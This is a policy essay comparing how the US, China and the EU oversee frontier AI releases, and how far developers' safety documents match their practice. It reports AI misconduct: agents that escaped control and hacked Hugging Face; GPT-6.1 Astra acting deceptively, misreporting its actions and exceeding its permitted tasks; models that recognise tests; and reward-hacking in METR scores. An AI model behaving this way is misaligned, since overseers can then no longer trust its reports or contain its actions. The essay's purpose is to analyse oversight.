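The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish criteria for trusted partners. Adding an assessor would take time,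 but the Federation thinks the delay is manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

NIST also houses the government's civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

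CAISI published some evaluations, but the administration reportedly told it to stop (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent head. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Former officials told the news agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

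Critics fear that the White House could suppress or soften findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. With more money it could test more models, but the public would learn little if it still couldn't publish the results.

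In the autumn the administration turned towards self-regulation. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, an internal safety team, outside auditors and reviews by their boards. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

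CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies set dates for these promises. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so a bad audit wouldn't by itself let an official block a release.

### Does Washington approve releases?

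In its August blueprint, ARI claims the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The White House formally maintains in the June order that the voluntary scheme involves no licensing or preclearance. Yet when the Commerce Department lifted its controls, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

These statements can be reconciled because the June order limits only what its own section on frontier models authorises, and the department's export powers come from a separate law. A developer that needs no approval under the voluntary scheme may therefore still need it under an export order. For 18 days in June, Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer Fable 5.

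ARI's word "regularly" is harder to verify. The two well-documented cases are the order to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI, both from June. There may have been others, because a developer that quietly agrees to a request leaves no public record. ARI's criticism of the criteria is better supported, since no published rule stated which test result would lead to a restriction for either company. The White House could answer much of the criticism without revealing the classified tests by publishing how many models it had reviewed, how many releases it had asked developers to delay or limit, and for how long.

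### China's permission regime

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since 15 August 2023, require security assessments and filings for generative AI services that are offered to the public and can influence opinion or mobilise people. This category is broad enough to include general chatbots.

In the EU, a developer files its Model Report without waiting for an answer. In China, a company in practice needs a successful filing before it can open its service to the general public. The company assesses the service and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provincial office reviews them, and then the national office decides. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. An app built on a model that has already passed usually needs only a simpler local registration.

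A technical document from 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, shows what the assessment measures. The company had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. On a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. The 5 per cent limit is sensible because without it a company could pass with a model that refuses nearly everything.

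Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. A model could pass the tests for these risks and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The measures also don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. China has the strictest control over launches of any regime described here, but aims it mainly at what chatbots say to the public.

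The measures set no expiry date for a successful filing, though the authorities can suspend a service for serious violations. The measures also set no deadline for the security assessment. They provide no appeal process of their own, but a company can in principle ask for reconsideration or go to court under general administrative law.

### What the European Commission can do

Under the AI Act, Larkfield doesn't need permission to release a model in the EU. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, mostly through the AI Office. If officials doubted Larkfield's report on its October model, they could take the following steps:

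1. They ask for documents and information.
2. If the documents don't settle whether Larkfield complies, they evaluate the model. They can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. They may appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
3. They can discuss the problem with Larkfield and make any safeguards that it offers legally binding.
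4. They can require Larkfield to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. The Commission can fine Larkfield up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Act describes the fourth step as a request, but a provider that ignores it risks the fine. The restriction has no automatic end date. Larkfield could challenge it in the EU's courts, normally within two months, but would have to obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it. If Larkfield contested a fine, the court could cancel, reduce or increase it. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

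The Commission doesn't have to show that a disaster is imminent, so its power is broader than the powers in the American proposals. But officials may not see the full Model Report until the model is on the market. Evaluating the model takes more time, and customers continue to use it meanwhile.

### Emergency powers in the American proposals

Several American proposals would give the government an explicit power to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER bill would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, but would normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the conditions for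 lifting it.

Anthropic's draft bill, which reached lawmakers by October, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before blocking a release. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that the rules in Anthropic's earlier policy outline apply to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

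Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, negotiated a separate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, though the negotiators hadn't agreed how far this power should go. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

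ARI would let a few senior officials, named by office in the law, act immediately to halt development, internal use or release, order particular safeguards, or take a model out of service. They would then have 72 hours to ask a court for an extension.

| | FRONTIER bill, July text | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Not law | Private draft | No published text; talks stalled in September | Advocacy proposal |
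| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three listed causes | Model judged unsafe | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | The government; details unsettled | Senior officials, then a court |
| Length | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one; renewal needs a fresh finding | Not public | Not settled | 72 hours, longer if the government goes to court |
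| Challenge | Fast administrative hearing, then federal courts in Washington | The judge rules before any halt | Federal court | Court decides on the extension; normal appeals follow |

Suppose officials become alarmed about Larkfield's model on 12 October. Under the FRONTIER bill, a provisional order issued that day would expire on 26 November. If the secretary then issued a final order, it could last until 24 February, and he could renew it after a new finding. Under ARI's plan, the order would lapse on 15 October unless the government had gone to court. Under Anthropic's draft, Larkfield could keep the model running until a judge ruled, though American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency.

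ARI's arrangement seems the best of these for a fast-moving danger. Officials can act before they have a complete case, but they soon have to show their evidence to someone outside the government. ARI would also let an order lapse if the court took too long. This protects Larkfield from an indefinite halt, but it could put a dangerous model back into use.

The FRONTIER bill gives the secretary more discretion, but he would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer requested one, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find one such penalty cheaper than withdrawing its main product. Executives would take the threat of prosecution more seriously, since wilful violations would be crimes.

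All four powers depend on someone noticing the danger. Under both the FRONTIER bill and Anthropic's draft, outside assessors who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. ARI would require its examiners to report imminent severe risks immediately, even if neither the federal standards nor the developer's framework covered them. That requirement might catch Larkfield's unusually persuasive model, which a regulator could miss if it only checked the company against the company's own list of dangers.

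A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it leaves the government without a response to dangers that are serious but not yet imminent. Baker Botts points out that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power might still have been usable, since it depends on foreseeable risk rather than past harm. But officials would need evidence linking a particular model to a disaster of that size, and they might not have it until very late.

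Two of the proposals would also restrict the government's other powers. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the FRONTIER bill, though an agency might still restrict one for another reason, such as the ordinary aims of export control. Anthropic's draft would go further and bar every federal body except Commerce from suspending a model, and Commerce would need a judge's approval. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule because it recently lost two products to an export order. But the rule would also make the government produce evidence, which the June order didn't require it to do in public. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER bill.

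Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER bill and might advance it without her Republican co-author. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called for a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The periods and penalties in the table may change before any of these proposals comes to a vote.

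### Reviewing releases or reviewing frameworks

Each release review causes a delay, but often a shorter one than its official length. If Larkfield still has 20 days of its own testing to do when a 30-day government review begins, the review adds only ten days. It adds the full 30 if officials won't start until the model is finished. A single framework review avoids these repeated delays, but officials can't learn from it what capabilities the October model turned out to have.

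That information is the main advantage of reviewing releases. Examiners can test the actual model with its safeguards, and may find an ability that nobody predicted in January. But by then Larkfield's staff may have used the model for months, and Larkfield will have paid to train it, so it has every reason to dispute a bad result. A framework review can influence the safeguards while Larkfield still has time to build them. Release examiners also find only what they look for, as the Chinese tests and the American cyber benchmark illustrate.

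Accountability depends more on whether officials make a formal decision than on which they review, a framework or a release. If a named official blocks the October model and gives written reasons, a judge can compare those reasons with the evidence about that model. If someone at the White House phones Larkfield and asks it to wait, nobody has clearly made a decision, and Larkfield may not want to complain about an office it will deal with again next month. A framework approval can be just as opaque if officials don't publish what they checked.

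Reviewers can mistakenly approve dangerous models or block safe ones. Suppose the government tests 30 releases a year, one of which is dangerous. Its test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. In an average year, officials will block 0.9 dangerous models and 2.9 safe ones (0.1 × 29), so about three-quarters of the blocked models will be safe.

The test is still useful, since preventing a disaster may justify three unnecessary delays. But the false alarms are a reason to follow a bad result with a second test instead of a long ban. If the second test is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, the number of safe models blocked falls from 2.9 to 0.29, while the number of dangerous models caught falls from 0.9 to 0.81. Officials have to decide which mistake is worse, and for the most dangerous capabilities they may reasonably hold a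 model back after a single bad result.

A mistake in a framework review is more likely to affect several releases. If an official approves a cyber threshold that is far too high, all six of Larkfield's releases that year can pass under it. Reviewing each release separately gives examiners six chances to notice the problem, but they will miss it every time if they rely on the same bad test.

Many regulators become too cautious because they can expect public blame if they clear a model that later causes a disaster, while few people notice the benefits lost when they block a safe one. In 2026 the American government also faced pressure to clear models, because the president feared losing the country's lead. Publishing each decision and later checking whether it was right would help correct both biases.

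The choice between the two kinds of review matters less for a model that Larkfield hosts itself, because an authority that can quickly stop the model can correct a mistake after launch. No authority can do that once the weights are published, so even if regulation is otherwise light, there is a good case for requiring Larkfield to wait for outside testing before it publishes a model's weights.

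## Whether the documents match what developers do

Officials who review a framework or a model report rely mostly on what the developer has written. Their review is worth little if the developer skips the tests it promised or leaves bad results out of the report. Outsiders can fairly easily compare a document with a list of what it should contain. It is much harder to find out what happened inside the company, so most of the published evidence is about the documents.

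### Studies that score the documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies, including their frameworks and testing. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores how much companies disclose.

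*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of frameworks to see whether companies told readers what had changed. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) examines what system cards and other documents disclose about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions during training.

| Study | Sample | Scoring | Scorers and their agreement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
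| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100% | Four researchers, who revised scores until few disagreements remained | 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, evidence up to 3 June 2026 | 37 indicators in six domains | Seven experts; only their average grades are public | C+ to F |
| Stanford CRFM | 13 companies | 100 indicators | The index team, using companies' own reports where available | Mean of 41 out of 100 |
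| Zhu | 710 commitments in 12 pairs of framework versions | Whether the company's account identified each material change | The author and several AI models; agreement of about 0.6 on the hardest question, where 1 is perfect | Accounts failed to identify 64% of changes clearly |
| *Benchmark Contamination* | 38 documents | Eight variables | Two coders; 76% agreement, against 69% expected by chance | System cards disclosed the least |

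SaferAI's scores are very low partly because its standard is so high. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best provision any of the twelve companies had written on each point would score only 54 per cent. But that is three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their rivals. No company scored above 10 per cent for committing to look for kinds of danger nobody had listed, and none reached 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which received the third-highest score.

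A company's rank can depend heavily on the criteria used to score it, so a single score could mislead a buyer about how open the company is. xAI tied for last place in Stanford's index, with 14 points out of 100. In the same month, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reported that xAI was among the developers whose documentation scored about 80 per cent on the paper's own criteria. That study gave most weight to safety information and used language models to score 50 AI models for less than $3 in total. The two studies also examined different xAI models.

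A change in an index's scores over time may partly reflect changes to its indicators. The mean score in Stanford's index fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025, but Stanford CRFM had made several indicators harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent.

Zhu comes closer to measuring behaviour, because writing an honest account of a revision is itself something a company does. Companies had published some account for eight of the twelve pairs of versions, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these changes entirely. For another 134, they gave the general subject but omitted what had changed or the direction of the change. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced a threshold of roughly twice the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", and announced that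 it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Companies were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. Their accounts failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of weakened commitments, against 52 per cent of strengthened ones. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. That share falls to about 48 per cent if the 173 new commitments also count as changes. Companies appear to have loosened many of their existing commitments while adding many new ones.

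These numbers need some caution. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and the AI coders were all versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied. Two of them agreed with Zhu only moderately on whether a company had announced a change fully, partly or not at all, though they agreed closely on whether the commitment had become weaker.

California requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks, but this has not visibly led them to identify those changes more clearly. They failed to clearly identify 60 per cent of changes before the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67 per cent afterwards, though the difference could easily be chance, with only eight pairs of versions to compare. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction, which seems easy and sensible. Anthropic has kept a changelog for the compliance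 framework it uses under California law, but it withdrew the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

### What a score leaves out

A developer that promises to test its models every month but doesn't will score higher on any study of documents than one that tests every week but never mentions it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that they can check whether a framework has a threshold but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model.

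The Future of Life Institute grades companies on more than their safety frameworks, but it still has to assume that official reports are truthful. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published safety frameworks, yet the institute gave each a D− in that category, largely because of the Chinese rules they operate under. A grade can therefore reflect the rules that apply to a company as much as the company's own work.

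High scores for complete reporting may also lead companies to believe their testing is good, even though a complete report can describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that developers could present a high completeness score as evidence of rigour. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that reports were often incomplete. Of 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, only seven stated what access, computing power and time the evaluators had.

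Evidence about what developers do is scarcer. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. The low score for security may partly reflect secrecy, because outsiders can look for a watermark but can rarely inspect a company's security.

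### Late, missing and disputed reports

A missing report is the easiest failure to spot. According to Stanford HAI, Google was significantly late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 in 2025, and British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments. Google had said it considered the early version experimental. Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4.

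xAI's case raises a more serious question about its framework. The company had committed to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues add that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4's cyber results exceeded them. The final version, published in August, no longer had those thresholds. A draft doesn't bind anyone, but dropping a limit just after a model has passed it is exactly the kind of change that ought to come with an explanation.

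Products built on a model can go undocumented even when the model has a report. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a survey that identified 13 highly autonomous AI agents. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them.

The first prominent allegation under Senate Bill 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as High for cyber risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. The group argued that a High cyber rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

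OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework requires the safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not show this in tests. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify it. It also said that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

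OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but it published the clarification with the model that benefited from it, and the conclusion about autonomy depended on tests that OpenAI acknowledged had limits. A company that finds its own rule ambiguous should clarify it before it knows which reading it needs. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

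The July attack on Hugging Face was much more harmful, yet The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the disclosure and enforcement rules of Senate Bill 53 did not cover it. Under that law, a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other incidents also count, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, but breaking into another company's computers does not count by itself. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

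California used its general powers instead. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation into the attack and wider monitoring of whether the AI industry complies with state law. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide inquiry and that attorneys general from 15 states also sought information from OpenAI.

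On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack of Hugging Face. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. Bonta also points out that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports.

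OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. This doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI described its testing incorrectly, though it may be a reasonable complaint about fairness. The court has not yet ruled on the allegation. If the case reaches trial, internal records could show what the monitoring system recorded and when staff saw it, which no study of published documents can do.

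### A release that OpenAI called off

Internal tests can lead a developer to withhold a valuable product. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, didn't always accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

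GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. A persistent model is less likely to give up on a hard task, but it may also continue when it should stop and ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating its actions.

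This is good evidence that OpenAI's staff can stop a launch, and the decision presumably hurt the company in some way, but it is weaker evidence that the published framework constrains releases. The reports describe an internal standard for safety and alignment but do not link the decision to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also both set the standard and judged the result.

Outsiders could verify that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't released in October, but little else. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original news report didn't name. Without the tests, scores and pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly, or whether the previous version would have passed.

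A cancelled model also leaves a gap in the public record, because California requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. By December AISI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI published the cancelled model's results on the two tests, readers could see whether OpenAI had fixed the problem in the successor. The public also can't tell how often companies stop a release after such a result, because companies have more reason to announce the releases they stop than the ones they allow.

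### How a truthful report can mislead

A developer can report exactly what happened in a test and still give readers the wrong idea. One of METR's main measures is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Cheating means getting the score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a bug in the scoring program.

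The highest figure, which counts every such run as a success, is about 24 times the lowest, which counts them all as failures. METR did not treat these figures as robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Suppose Larkfield's framework requires stronger safeguards at 40 hours, the threshold for the higher cyber tier in METR's example framework. If Larkfield's model produced the same three results, the company could truthfully report 11.3 hours and release the model without those safeguards, while another company with identical test runs could report 71 hours and have to add them. Treating cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work honestly, but finding a flaw in the scoring program is also a skill an attacker could use. The developer should therefore choose the scoring rule before the test,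 publish how often the model cheated, and give the result under each reasonable rule.

If a model recognises tests, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra may have done, a report can describe its test results accurately and still understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.2 per cent of runs (0.1 × 2 per cent), a tenth of the rate in ordinary use.

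More tests of the same kind won't solve this, because they will only make the 0.2 per cent estimate more precise. Testers need to make the tests harder to recognise, or compare the results with monitoring of real use.

Testers with little time mainly miss rare failures and slow attacks. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). Users may run that many tasks within minutes of a popular launch. A report should therefore state how long outside testers had to test the model, as METR's note on Opus 5.5 does.

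Contamination can also distort scores. If the answers to a test of safe behaviour were in the training data, the model may have memorised them without behaving any more safely elsewhere. That makes disclosure important, but *Benchmark Contamination* found that system cards disclosed the least of the documents it examined. However, its two coders agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

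### What makes a false statement costly

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation also applies to materially false statements about compliance. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can sue for noncompliance. Delaying a release by one day could cost Larkfield far more than the penalty for skipping a promised test, even if Larkfield were certain to be caught.

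The lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident shows another way to impose costs on a developer. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California seeks only $2,500 per violation, but also wants the court to make OpenAI introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. Such an order could change how the company works. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations; 400 would add up to $1 million.

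Enforcement also requires people who can understand the evidence. Hirst and Hossain of the law firm Jenner & Block report that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The threat of penalties has not yet clearly worked. By November the state had opened an investigation, issued a subpoena and filed a lawsuit, but news reports of the suit describe no claim under Senate Bill 53.

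Employees are often the only people who know that a report leaves something out. California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that once an employee shows that retaliation probably occurred, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. The court may also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

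These protections are useful, but it is hard to tell whether they have worked. If a warning leads a company to correct a report before publication, the public may never hear about it. Companies can also promise employees more protection than they provide. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

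There is better evidence that outside access helps. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol revealed a weakness in the scores that would not have been visible from a single number. AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Public documents help too. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI only because it had both a framework and a model report to compare, and the dispute at least showed how OpenAI interpreted its own rule.

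California has tried to increase the number of outside auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, though neither law requires developers to commission an audit.

Publicity and legal deadlines may already have improved some documents, though their effects are hard to separate. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index after publishing a more detailed framework, and several other companies expanded theirs as American and European deadlines approached. But a longer framework doesn't show that a company has become more careful.

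Repeated testing after release makes it harder for a developer to maintain a false or outdated claim. If each outside test has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a problem, four independent tests have about a 76 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.7^4). The benefit shrinks if all four use the same method or the model recognises them all as tests. Evaluators should therefore vary the tests and run them on the version customers use, without telling the developer the date in advance.
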